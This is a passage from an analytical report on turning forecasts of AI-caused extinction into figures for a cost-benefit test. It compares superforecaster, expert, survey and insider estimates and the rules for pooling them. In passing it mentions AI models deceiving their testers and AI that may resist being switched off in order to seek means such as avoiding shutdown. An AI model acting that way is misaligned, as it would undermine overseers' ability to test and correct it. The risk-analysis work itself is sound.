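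Forecasters seldom believe that the hazard is constant, though assuming so is convenient. Tournament participants also estimated the probability of extinction by 2030 and by 2050. The superforecasters' medians were 0.0001 percent by 2030 and 0.03 percent by 2050, and the AI experts' were 0.02 and 1.1 percent. The table converts the tournament's answers, and those of the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel for the same dates, to percent per decade. It treats each group's medians as if they came from one forecaster.

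| Forecast | Spread evenly | Until 2030 | 2030–2050 | 2050–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022: extinction | 0.05 | 0.0001 | 0.015 | 0.07 |
| AI experts, 2022: extinction | 0.4 | 0.03 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| AI researchers, 2023: extinction or disempowerment, 100 years | 0.5 | – | – | – |
| LEAP experts, 2026: over 10% die | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| LEAP experts, 2026: over 10% die, slow AI progress | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
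| LEAP experts, 2026: over 10% die, rapid AI progress | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

The superforecasters placed more than 90 percent of their risk after 2050. For a programme that runs from 2027 to 2036, their answers imply a risk of about 0.01 percent, a fifth of the constant-hazard figure. The LEAP experts' answers for rapid progress, by contrast, imply a hazard about twice as high before 2050 as after it.

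In the extreme case, all the danger comes in the decade when advanced AI arrives. If that is the programme's decade, the AI researchers' estimate for the decade is the full 5 percent, ten times the constant-hazard figure. If it is a later decade, the risk during the programme is zero. An analyst who puts 60 percent of the century's risk in the programme's decade gets 3 percent. The assumed timing therefore determines whether the AI researchers' figure is above or below the programme's break-even probability of 1 percent. The superforecasters' figure is below break-even whatever the timing, since it would be 0.38 percent even if all the risk fell in the programme's decade.

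Forecasters disagree about how soon most of the risk would come. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of extinction if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, had arrived by 2070. The median AI expert gave 6 percent by 2100 and 7 percent by 2200, which puts nearly all of the risk before 2100. The superforecasters gave 1 and 3 percent, which puts two thirds of it in the following century. In his spending model, Jones assumes a one-time risk that arrives after about ten years. A user of that model should enter the total risk for the dangerous period, since a per-decade average over a century would be far too low.

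### The condition

Some estimates assume that advanced AI arrives, and others allow for the possibility that it does not. If the catastrophe cannot happen without advanced AI, the two are related by

**P(catastrophe) = P(advanced AI arrives) × P(catastrophe, given arrival)**

Suppose one analyst puts the chance that advanced AI arrives in the programme's decade at 50 percent, and the chance that it then causes a catastrophe within the decade at 10 percent. Another puts these chances at 10 percent and 50 percent. Both therefore estimate a 5 percent chance of an AI catastrophe in the decade. If advanced AI arrives early in the decade, the first analyst's estimate rises to about 10 percent and the second's to about 50 percent.

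The 78 superforecasters who took part in the survey after the tournament had given a median probability of 0.225 percent for AI-caused extinction by 2100. Their median rose to 1 percent on the assumption of AGI by 2070. If the risk without AGI is zero, a rough calculation from these medians implies about a 22 percent chance of AGI by 2070. An analyst who now puts that chance at 90 percent and accepts the superforecasters' 1 percent would estimate the extinction risk at 0.9 percent, four times their original figure.

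The follow-up question was about human extinction and didn't name AI as the cause. In the main tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction from all causes was already 1 percent, so some of the apparent increase may be unrelated to AGI.

The LEAP panel's scenarios are also hard to weight. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* pointed out that an early report presented 23 percent as the probability of rapid progress, when experts had predicted what share of the panel would later say that the rapid scenario fitted best. Someone could expect 23 percent of the panel to choose that scenario and still be certain that another would fit better. The institute corrected its wording. To combine the slow and rapid figures, an analyst needs a separate estimate of how likely each scenario is.

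Which version to use depends on when the policy costs money. The illustrative programme costs the same whether or not advanced AI arrives, so the analyst should use the unconditional figure. A rule that applies only to AI systems able to replace any worker costs little until someone can build such a system. Its costs and benefits both depend on arrival, so the analyst should compare them using the conditional figure. Jones likewise assumes that AI will be developed and asks how much to spend on its risks. Multiplying an unconditional forecast by the chance of arrival discounts for that chance twice.

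### Expected mitigation

Forecasters try to predict what will happen, including what people will do to prevent a catastrophe. Hadshar reports that some tournament participants lowered their estimates because they expected successful regulation, a growing field of AI safety research, and reluctance to let AI control critical systems. Other participants expected regulation to fail.

Jones's model requires the risk "with zero mitigation effort", which he sets at 1 percent. He cites the AI researchers' medians of 5 and 10 percent to show that experts take the danger seriously, but the researchers could assume any amount of safety work. In his main example, the recommended spending cuts the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent, so a forecaster who expected that spending would estimate 0.67 percent. If an analyst entered that figure as the risk without mitigation, the model would recommend too little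 spending, because the figure already leaves out the risk that the spending would remove.

Analysts can estimate the risk without mitigation by dividing the forecast by the share of the risk expected to remain after mitigation. If a forecaster says 5 percent and expects safety work to remove half the risk, the risk without that work is 10 percent.

Noetel's study of AI experts gives some idea of the size of this correction, because the experts answered for two scenarios. If governments and companies kept their existing practices and added no measures specific to AI, the experts put the chance of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities at 21.5 percent within five years. With "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts, they put it at 12 percent. For misaligned AI, the figure fell from about 17 to 9 percent. A catastrophe in this study could be a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so the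 percentages themselves can't be used here. The proportional fall of a little under half is more informative, though preventing extinction may be harder or easier than preventing smaller disasters. The experts also had to imagine what the measures would be. Even the higher figures assume some safety work, because existing practices already include it.

The analyst should use the 10 percent baseline to value all safety work together, and the 5 percent baseline to value a new programme on top of work that will go ahead anyway. Using 10 percent for the new programme would credit it with the results of that other work.

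The opposite mistake is to count the same safety work twice. Suppose the forecaster's 5 percent estimate already includes the effect of a research effort that halves the risk. An analyst who halves the 5 percent again to value that effort will calculate a benefit of 2.5 percentage points and a remaining risk of 2.5 percent. But the effort cuts the risk from 10 percent to 5 percent, so the benefit is 5 percentage points and the remaining risk is 5 percent.

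Forecasters may also have given the policy some chance of adoption. If that chance is a, and the policy would remove a share s of the risk, the baseline is the forecast divided by (1 − a × s). This correction is larger for more effective policies. With a 50 percent chance of adoption, a 5 percent forecast implies a baseline of only 5.3 percent for the illustrative programme, which removes a tenth of the risk, but 8.3 percent for a ban that would remove 80 percent of it.

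Analysts should also check why a forecast has fallen over time. Ord notes that for climate change, lower emissions reduced the danger itself, while better evidence about how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide reduced only the estimate of it. Analysts should lower their estimate of AI risk without safety work if forecasts fall because researchers learn that AI was never so dangerous, but not if they fall because safety work succeeds.

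### Checklist

The right-hand column of this checklist converts the AI researchers' 5 percent estimate for use with the illustrative programme. The conversion uses Redwood's death toll and the assumption that 60 percent of the century's risk falls in the programme's decade. Spreading the risk evenly over the century would instead give about 0.25 percent.

| Check | What the analyst should establish | 5% over 100 years |
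|---|---|---|
| Event | Which outcomes and causes count, and what share of the total loss they represent | Half of humanity dies on average: 2.5% |
| Period | How much of the risk falls within the policy's lifetime | 60% of it: 1.5% |
| Condition | Whether the forecast assumes advanced AI, and whether the policy's costs depend on it | Neither: still 1.5% |
| Mitigation | Which safety efforts the forecast assumes, and whether the policy is one of them | Only efforts that will go ahead anyway: still 1.5% |

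## Deciding whose estimate deserves more weight

Much of the disagreement between estimates remains after they are converted to a common event and period. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and AI experts answered the same question about extinction by 2100. The superforecasters' median was 0.38 percent, and the AI experts' was 3 percent. An analyst who has to enter one number must decide how much to trust each group.

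Superforecasters have a record of accurate predictions and are practiced at telling a 2 percent chance from a 10 percent one, but most of them don't work on AI. AI researchers know the technology, though few have had their predictions scored. Safety specialists have studied this particular danger, often because they already feared it. Company insiders see new systems before anyone else, but their income depends on those systems.

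These labels only loosely predict an individual's answer. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, note that a quarter of the tournament's AI experts put the extinction risk at 0.25 percent or less, below the superforecasters' median. According to a comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, the 5th and 95th percentiles of the tournament's answers were about one in a million and 37 percent.

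### Track records

Much of the superforecasters' reputation rests on a claim that the best amateurs beat American intelligence analysts by 30 percent. Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin checked this claim in *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (Institute for Progress, 2023). They found an unpublished study with a 35 percent difference, but its researchers had pooled the amateurs' forecasts by a better method than the analysts'. A fair comparison put the amateurs about 10 percent ahead, which was not statistically significant. Yagudin helps run a forecasting group, so he had no obvious motive to understate the amateurs' advantage.

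Leech and Yagudin also describe a project on 217 forecasting problems about infectious disease. Experienced forecasters did 3 percent better than the average expert, and experts who also had forecasting experience did best.

The case for forecasters rests on incentives as well as accuracy. Leech and Yagudin suggest that professional obligations or fear for their reputations may stop experts from giving their true opinion, while a forecaster's standing depends on a public score. But forecasters can be slow to recognise an abrupt change. American intelligence described the risk of a Russian invasion of Ukraine as notable in early December 2021, while users of the forecasting site Metaculus didn't put it above 50 percent until mid-February 2022.

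### What happened on the tournament's near-term questions

The tournament allows a more direct comparison, because both groups also forecast events whose outcomes are now known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers by mid-2025. The most accurate group of participants outscored the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, a difference that was not statistically significant. For comparison, a sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

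On AI the groups did differ. The table gives the probability, in percent, that each group had assigned to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3 | 21.4 |
| Score reached on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects | 7.2 | 25 |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test with long passages | 20.1 | 43.5 |
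| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3 | 8.6 |
| Average | 9.7 | 24.6 |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. One way to turn this into a weight is to use Bayes' rule and divide the probability that experts gave each outcome by the probability that superforecasters gave it. The ratio runs from 2.2 for the reading test to 3.7 for the Olympiad. Multiplying all four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but that is correct only if the results were independent, and rapid progress in language models drove all four. Together they are probably worth little more than a single test, so a weight of roughly 3 to 1 is more reasonable.

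Even that ratio applies only to the speed of AI progress, which is one ingredient of the risk. The climate questions are another reason for caution. A kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Experts also overestimated the capture of carbon dioxide from the air by more than superforecasters did. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. The same pattern would appear if experts simply tend to be optimistic about the pace of their own field.

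People who worry about AI can forecast it well over short periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines the predictions of 421 people, three quarters of whom saw more than a 10 percent chance that machines better than humans at every task would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Their median forecast for the best score on a very hard mathematics benchmark was 40 percent, and the actual best was 40.7 percent. They did worse on revenue and public opinion. They expected three leading AI companies to reach combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion, and they expected public concern about technology to rise far more than it did. Respondents who thought such machines would arrive by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected them later. These forecasts were for about one year ahead, so their scores can't be compared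 with the tournament's.

Superforecasters have changed their minds about AI since 2022. In the spring 2026 round of the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel, superforecasters who had also answered in summer 2025 rated AI's impact by 2040 at 7.89 on a ten-point scale, up from 7.50. That increase was about twice the experts'. Their median date for AI that outperforms top professionals at non-physical work is now 2047, three years before the experts'. The 0.38 percent figure dates from when superforecasters expected slower progress, so it shouldn't get full weight as their current view, although nobody has published a newer median for the same question.

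### From three years ahead to a century ahead

The Forecasting Research Institute found that correlations between participants' accuracy on the near-term questions and their estimates of various long-run risks were all close to zero. The accuracy scores therefore give an analyst little reason to favor a higher or lower estimate of extinction risk.

People may also do well on the near-term questions simply by always expecting things to stay the same. A simple rule that predicted no change did at least as well as individual participants, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't occur. Someone with that habit would give a low probability of catastrophe whether or not one was coming.

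Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no track record could show how well someone estimates very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One reports it exactly, and the other does the same but never goes below 1 percent. An evaluator would need about a hundred million forecasts from each to have a 95 percent chance of giving the first a better score under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

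Those totals are so high partly because the example gives the two forecasters different events. If both answered the same questions, as tournament participants did, the first total would fall to about 100,000 by a rough calculation. The gap in dispute here is also much easier to detect. If one person gives 0.38 percent to each of 63 independent events, another gives 5 percent, and none of the events happens, that outcome is 20 times as likely under the first person's estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor's other objection is harder to answer. They argue that nothing resembles an AI catastrophe closely enough for skill at predicting it to carry over. A record of forecasts on 63 wars or epidemics would measure only how well the forecaster judges those kinds of events.

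*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting tournament that rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers, since nobody can score a forecast of extinction. It reports that participants strongly concerned about AI overestimated other people's forecasts of AI risk. They also gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. Karger and colleagues think this fits people who look for confirmation of their beliefs when the danger of being proved wrong is remote. But someone who expects danger only from much more capable AI would honestly give the same pattern of forecasts. The overestimates of other people's forecasts are harder to explain away, and they suggest that the most worried participants mostly talk to people who agree with them.

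Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on any of these probabilities. Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, is more sympathetic to that position than most people who share her concern about AI. She writes that scientific standards of evidence let people with different starting assumptions reach some agreement. But meeting those standards can be slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming effect of carbon dioxide emissions in 1896, and the first report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change came 94 years later. AI Impacts adds that policy decisions depend on guesses about the future anyway. A ministry that rejects the illustrative programme because it distrusts all the estimates makes the same choice as one that believes the risk is below 1 percent.

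### Eight weeks of argument

If one side were missing something, a long discussion should reveal it. Forecasts moved little during the tournament, but some participants later said their energy and incentives had faded by the time the two camps met. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people selected because they disagreed. The sceptical side had nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned side had eleven domain experts, whom the organisers found through the effective altruism community and the staff of Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

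Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25 to 20 percent. The sceptics' arguments contributed little to that fall. Of six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

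Misunderstanding was not the main problem, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Nor did they differ much about whether powerful AI would arrive. Both sides put the chance of AI that outperforms humans in over 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100 at about 90 percent. They disagreed about four later steps:

- how long AI would take to go far beyond human abilities in every field
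- how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for advanced AI
- how well society would respond to the danger

The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected it in 2450. The two groups' estimates for a wider set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years were close, at 40 percent for the concerned group and 30 percent for the sceptics. Some sceptics considered themselves worried, and one said that a 1 percent risk is high. But a ministry that values a ten-year programme by the lives of people now alive would give no weight to a danger that arrives in 2450.

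These disagreements came from different starting points. Sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned side began from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived, and put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. Both starting points are defensible, and scores on near-term forecasts don't show which one suits AI better.

One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. That may be sensible, since a trusted colleague usually has a reason for changing their mind. It also means that ten forecasters from one circle provide much less information than ten independent forecasters. The figures of 20 and 0.12 percent also should not serve as the upper and lower limits of expert opinion, because the organisers picked people for how strongly they disagreed.

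### Who ends up in each group

Of the experts who entered the tournament, 51 percent dropped out before the end, compared with 19 percent of superforecasters. Taking part meant months of work that felt unpaid for people with other jobs, whereas superforecasters enter forecasting tournaments by choice. With so many experts gone, the estimates of those who stayed could easily be higher or lower than those of the experts who left.

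The experts also came disproportionately from one community. About 42 percent had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of superforecasters, and 44 percent had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year on work related to existential risk. These figures cover all 80 experts, of whom 32 specialised in AI. Attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, whose median estimate was 25 percent, were an even more selected group. The commenter on the survey of attendees noted that researchers who study AI's present harms are unlikely to go to a meeting with that name.

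Narayanan and Kapoor think the same thing happens more mildly throughout AI. Believing that AI can change the world is a reason to become an AI researcher, and it also makes it easy to believe the change might be terrible. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect forecasters of a similar bias because the forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism. If so, even the superforecasters' figure is too high.

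The AI Impacts survey, the source of the 5 percent median, has attracted the most criticism on this point. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes several researchers who were invited to take part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main professional association for AI, declined after reading the questions because he thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective and some told respondents to assume that machines would outperform humans at everything. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, objecting that the survey asked about extinction without naming a mechanism. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face pointed out that the organisers had left out the main conferences on AI ethics, and guessed that junior people, who get less email, were more likely to reply. Other critics noted that AI Impacts had received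 money from funders linked to effective altruism.

None of the three versions of the extinction question contains the assumption that Dietterich disliked. In both 2022 and 2023, the question had a higher median answer when it named a mechanism, as van Erven wanted. On funding, AI Impacts replies that it has easily found money for this work, and that it would be odd to spend about $100,000 on payments meant to reduce bias and then introduce bias to please a donor.

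AI Impacts defends its survey mainly by pointing to who answered it. The invitation didn't mention risk. About 95 percent of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few people can have left in protest at the questions on extinction. Only 10 percent said they had been particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. The strongest evidence is that the median was still 5 percent among respondents who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little", so enthusiasts for AI safety cannot have produced that number.

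This answers the charge that activists swamped the survey, but it doesn't show what the other 85 percent of invited researchers think. AI Impacts calculates that the median would stay at 5 percent even if the least worried tenth had dropped out, which implies that at least 55 percent of respondents gave 5 percent or more. If the share was exactly 55 percent, the median for everyone invited would fall below 5 percent as long as fewer than 49 percent of non-respondents would have answered that high. A six-point difference between respondents and non-respondents is quite possible. For instance, AI Impacts found that women responded at about two thirds of the overall rate and expected less extreme outcomes, although researchers who had studied in Asia also responded less often and gave higher risks.

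The finding about people who had hardly considered the subject also weakens the survey as expert testimony. If researchers who can't remember thinking about smarter-than-human machines give the same answer as colleagues who read about them, 5 percent may be how technically trained people say "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". Dietterich doubts that most respondents analyzed the risk carefully, and AI Impacts itself recommends treating the answers as rough estimates. The survey is good evidence that concern is common among AI researchers, but much weaker evidence that the risk is 5 percent rather than 1 or 10.

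### Company insiders and their incentives

Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, argues that Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent sounds scientific and lends authority to a claim that has no data behind it. Harford likewise describes p(doom) as a made-up number. They are right that Hubinger's figure was not measured, but the same is true of the superforecasters' 0.38 percent. Insiders do, however, differ from other forecasters in the information they have and the incentives they face.

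An insider may know months early that a new model can deceive its testers or do its developers' work, which matters for forecasts of the next few years. That knowledge helps less in predicting how governments will react or whether a hostile AI could kill everyone.

Financial incentives can lead people at AI companies to overstate or understate the risk. Talk of extinction makes a product sound powerful and may encourage rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't. It can also frighten customers and invite regulation that costs the speaker's employer money. Employees who resign give up part of that financial interest. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* quotes one who said that AI companies are "gambling with our lives". Resigning over safety shows sincerity, but people who do so are likely to be among the most worried, so their views may not be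 representative. Selection also affects those who stay, because someone who thinks the risk negligible has little reason to take a safety job, and someone who thinks doom nearly certain may refuse to work for the company.

Insiders' public estimates are far from the median of a broader panel. The Forecasting Research Institute contrasts Dario Amodei's 25 percent with its LEAP experts' 2 percent by 2050, although the experts were forecasting a less extreme event. The experts also answered a defined question with a set date, so their forecasts can be scored, unlike an insider's remark in an interview.

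### What the experts disagree about

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with research or professional experience in AI. Their answers fell into two clusters, one treating AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, and the other treating it as an agent that may resist. Respondents also rated the statement that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI. On a scale where 5 means strong agreement, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and industry staff 3.57.

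Field also found that the least concerned participants knew least about safety research, but the evidence that ignorance explains low estimates is thin. Of all respondents, 63 percent had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek the same means, such as avoiding shutdown. Reading about safety may make people worry more, but worry may equally lead people to read about it, and the most concerned participants were slightly less familiar with practical machine learning. Only a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the ten or so safety researchers came from the fellowship programme with which Field is affiliated. In the much larger AI Impacts survey, people who had thought a lot about the subject gave risk estimates that were similar to, or only somewhat higher than, those of people who had not.

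*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) draws on eight years of interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, which features many prominent AI researchers. The researchers used language models to break each guest's argument into premises. Two human reviewers checked 200 arguments and had no reservations about 196 of them. The researchers then paired optimistic with pessimistic arguments about existential risk and looked for the premises on which each pair differed.

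About 40 percent of the underlying disagreements concerned causes and effects, 26 percent forecasts, 19 percent current facts, and 11 percent values. The share for current facts was half of what one would expect from how often speakers mentioned them. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, whose estimates are near opposite ends of the published range, both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure. Podcast guests are not a sample of experts, and what they say on air may not be what persuaded them. Still, the result agrees with that of the eight-week discussion, in which people could question one another directly.

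The analyst's task is somewhat easier because forecasters disagree about what AI will do rather than about values. A weighted average of their beliefs is still a belief about what AI will do, whereas an average across people with different values would be hard to interpret.

### Setting the weights

It is sensible to start by giving equal weight to superforecasters and to AI experts who forecast under the same rules, since the two groups were about equally accurate overall. The results on AI progress justify giving the experts more weight. How much more is a matter of judgment, but giving them two thirds of the weight seems easier to defend than nine tenths, because the speed of AI progress explains only part of the gap between the groups' estimates and because the experts were less accurate on climate technology.

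The AI Impacts survey can count as one more opinion, broad but shallow, and its 2,778 participants should not outweigh everyone else just because there are so many of them. Safety specialists and company insiders overlap so much in training, employers and friends that they are better treated as a single group. Its members were selected directly for being worried, which is a reason to give their median estimate a small weight but not to ignore what they know. A specific finding about a new model deserves attention whoever reports it.

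An analyst can also split the forecast at the arrival of very capable AI and weight the forecasters differently for each part. The record supports giving more weight to people who work on AI when estimating the chance that very capable AI arrives within the decade. Experience with AI is less of an advantage in estimating the chance that governments and companies then respond in time, and superforecasters have practice with questions about institutions.

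Exact weights are often unnecessary. If all the risk falls within the illustrative programme's decade, a simple weighted average of the tournament's two extinction medians, 0.38 and 3 percent, exceeds the 1 percent break-even point once the experts receive more than 24 percent of the weight. Nearly any reading of the evidence would support giving them that much. If only 60 percent of the risk falls in that decade, the experts' weight must reach 49 percent, so equal weights put the average almost exactly at the break-even point.

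## Combining estimates that disagree

Two analysts can agree on how much each forecaster deserves to count and still get different answers, because there are several ways to turn many probabilities into one. Such a method is a pooling rule. Four are in common use:

- The median is the middle forecast.
- The arithmetic mean is the sum of the probabilities divided by their number.
- For the geometric mean of odds, the analyst converts each probability p to odds, p ÷ (1 − p), multiplies the odds of all n forecasts, takes the nth root and converts the result back to a probability.
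- To extremize, the analyst raises the pooled odds to a power greater than 1 before converting them back, which pushes the result away from 50 percent.

The sceptics in the eight-week discussion estimated 0.12 percent, the tournament's superforecasters 0.38 percent and the AI researchers 5 percent. These estimates describe different events, so they are combined here only to show the arithmetic. The odds are about 1 to 832, 1 to 262 and 1 to 19. Their product is about 1 to 4.1 million, and the cube root of that, the geometric mean of the odds, is 1 to 161, or 0.62 percent. The table applies each pooled figure to the illustrative programme, which breaks even at 1 percent.

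| Pooling rule | Pooled risk | Expected benefit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.38% | $1.3 trillion | −$2.1 trillion |
| Arithmetic mean | 1.83% | $6.2 trillion | +$2.8 trillion |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.62% | $2.1 trillion | −$1.3 trillion |
| The same, extremized with a power of 1.5 | 0.05% | $0.2 trillion | −$3.2 trillion |

The programme passes the cost-benefit test under only one of the four rules, the arithmetic mean, although every row uses the same forecasts and weights.

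High answers dominate the arithmetic mean, as they did in the survey of AI researchers, but very low answers dominate the geometric mean of odds. If the 0.12 percent estimate were one in a million instead, the geometric mean would fall from 0.62 to 0.06 percent.

A single answer of zero makes the geometric mean zero. At least one in twenty of the AI researchers surveyed answered 0, so an analyst has to replace those answers with a positive number before applying this rule to the survey. For ten answers of 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 45 and 70 percent, replacing the 0 with 0.1 percent gives a geometric mean of odds of 5.3 percent, and replacing it with one in a million gives 2.7 percent.

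### The case for averaging probabilities

Suppose one of the three forecasters is right and the analyst has no idea which. The programme's benefit is then equally likely to be $0.4 trillion, $1.3 trillion or $17 trillion, so the expected benefit is $6.2 trillion. Only the arithmetic mean of the forecasters' probabilities gives that figure. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an essay against the geometric mean, makes this a central argument and adds that decisions depend on probabilities, not odds ratios. Moving from one in a million to one in ten thousand multiplies the odds by about 100, but it raises the programme's benefit by only a hundredth of its cost.

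The geometric mean also breaks the rule that the chances of two outcomes that can't both happen add up to the chance of one or the other. Suppose one forecaster gives extinction 1 percent and disempowerment 9 percent, another gives 9 and 1, and the two outcomes are defined so that they don't overlap. Both forecasters put the chance of one or the other at 10 percent, so the pooled figure for the combined event is 10 percent. But pooling each outcome separately gives about 3.1 percent for each, or 6.1 percent in total. The arithmetic mean gives 10 percent either way. One reader of the essay suggested rescaling the pooled figures until all the possible outcomes add up to 100 percent. The essay's author replied that the pooled chance of one outcome would then depend on which other questions the forecasters had answered.

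Another reader offered a counterexample in which nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth puts it at 1 in 10. The arithmetic mean is about 1 in 100, which would wrongly make tickets look like a good investment. Someone replied that people shouldn't simply average estimates when it's clear that a few are completely wrong, and suggested a kind of median instead. So the argument for the arithmetic mean holds only if every forecaster has a real chance of being right. People who call AI catastrophe a fantasy and people who call it nearly certain would each deny that the other has one.

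An analyst should convert probabilities to the policy's period before averaging them. If one forecaster puts the risk at 50 percent per decade and another at 1 percent, the average for the first decade is 25.5 percent. If humanity gets through that decade, the first forecaster looks less credible. Under Bayes' rule, that forecaster's weight falls from a half to about a third, and the average for the second decade drops to 17 percent. Applying 25.5 percent to every decade would overstate the later risk, even though neither forecaster expects the danger to decline.

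### The case for averaging odds

Supporters of the geometric mean value its consistency when new evidence arrives. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a thesis by Eric Neyman, describes three properties that one might want from a pooling rule:

- If all the forecasters agree, the pooled forecast is the one they agree on.
- The pooled probability of an event depends only on the forecasts for that event.
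- Pooling the forecasts and then updating on evidence gives the same result as updating first and then pooling.

No rule has all three. The arithmetic mean has the first two but lacks the third, which the geometric mean has.

Suppose two forecasters put the probability of catastrophe at 1 and 10 percent, and then a test gives a result that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The geometric mean of their odds rises from 3.2 to 25 percent, expressed as a probability, whether the analyst combines the forecasts before or after updating on the result. The arithmetic mean of their probabilities rises from 5.5 to 36.8 percent if the analyst combines the forecasts first, but only to 30.9 percent if the forecasters update first.

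Critics answer that the second calculation ignores the evidence the test gives about which forecaster to trust. If the test result had a 50 percent probability with a catastrophe coming and 5 percent without, the forecaster who said 10 percent gave it a 9.5 percent chance and the other gave it 5.45 percent. The first forecaster's weight should therefore rise from 50 to 64 percent, and the weighted arithmetic mean is then 36.8 percent whether the forecasts are averaged before or after updating on the test. This seems a full answer when the forecasters are rival models and one of them is correct.

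A stronger argument for the geometric mean is its record on questions with known answers. In 2014, Ville Satopää and colleagues compared pooling rules using 1,300 people's forecasts on 69 geopolitical questions. The geometric mean of odds beat both the median and the arithmetic mean, and its extremized version did best of all. The geometric mean also beat the other two on 899 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. With recent forecasts weighted more heavily, its average logarithmic penalty was 0.370, against 0.381 for the median and 0.392 for the arithmetic mean (lower is better). Without that weighting, the geometric mean's penalty was 0.410, worse than all three rules with it, so the choice of weights mattered at least as much as the choice of rule.

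Part of the geometric mean's advantage may come from forecasters' underconfidence. It usually lies further from 50 percent than the arithmetic mean, so it does well when forecasters as a group are too cautious. But when the analyst extremizes both means by the amount that best fits the Metaculus data, the geometric mean still scores slightly better, at 0.350 versus 0.355.

Neither test covers the kind of disagreement found in estimates of AI risk. About 36 percent of the Metaculus events happened, and the site recorded forecasts only between 1 and 99 percent. Two of the three forecasts in the worked example would fall outside that range. The logarithmic penalty also rewards a rule for distinguishing one in a thousand from one in a million, a difference that hardly matters to a budget.

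A simulation that another reader posted under *Average probabilities, not log odds* helps show when the geometric mean is the better choice. The simulated forecasters all watched the same stream of evidence but stopped at different times. Those who had seen more tended to give more extreme forecasts, so the geometric mean, which gives extreme forecasts more weight, did better. The simulation is a reasonable model of colleagues who share a general view of AI but differ in how much they know. It fits the two sides in the eight-week discussion poorly, because they understood each other's arguments but started from different assumptions about how the world changes.

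An analyst can therefore take the geometric mean within each camp and the arithmetic mean across camps. In the worked example, the geometric mean of 0.12 and 0.38 percent is 0.21 percent. Averaging that with the researchers' 5 percent, with equal weights, gives 2.6 percent. The programme passes as long as the researchers' camp gets more than about 16 percent of the weight.

### When extremizing helps

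People with separate pieces of evidence should be more confident together than any of them is alone. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example in which two experts start at 50 percent, study independent evidence and both arrive at 25 percent. Each expert's evidence cuts the odds to a third of their starting value. Together the evidence cuts them to a ninth, so the combined estimate should be 10 percent. If both had started at 10 percent and arrived at 25, each expert's evidence would have tripled the odds, and the combined estimate should be 50 percent.

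The pooled estimate should therefore be pushed away from the forecasters' starting point, which for a rare event can mean upwards. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) likewise says that the usual practice of moving an average towards 0 or 100 percent improves it only if the event's base rate is 50 percent. Nobody knows the base rate of AI catastrophe. If the three forecasters in the worked example all started from 0.1 percent, a power of 1.5 would raise the pooled figure from 0.62 to 1.5 percent. If they started from 50 percent, the same power would lower it from 0.62 to 0.05 percent.

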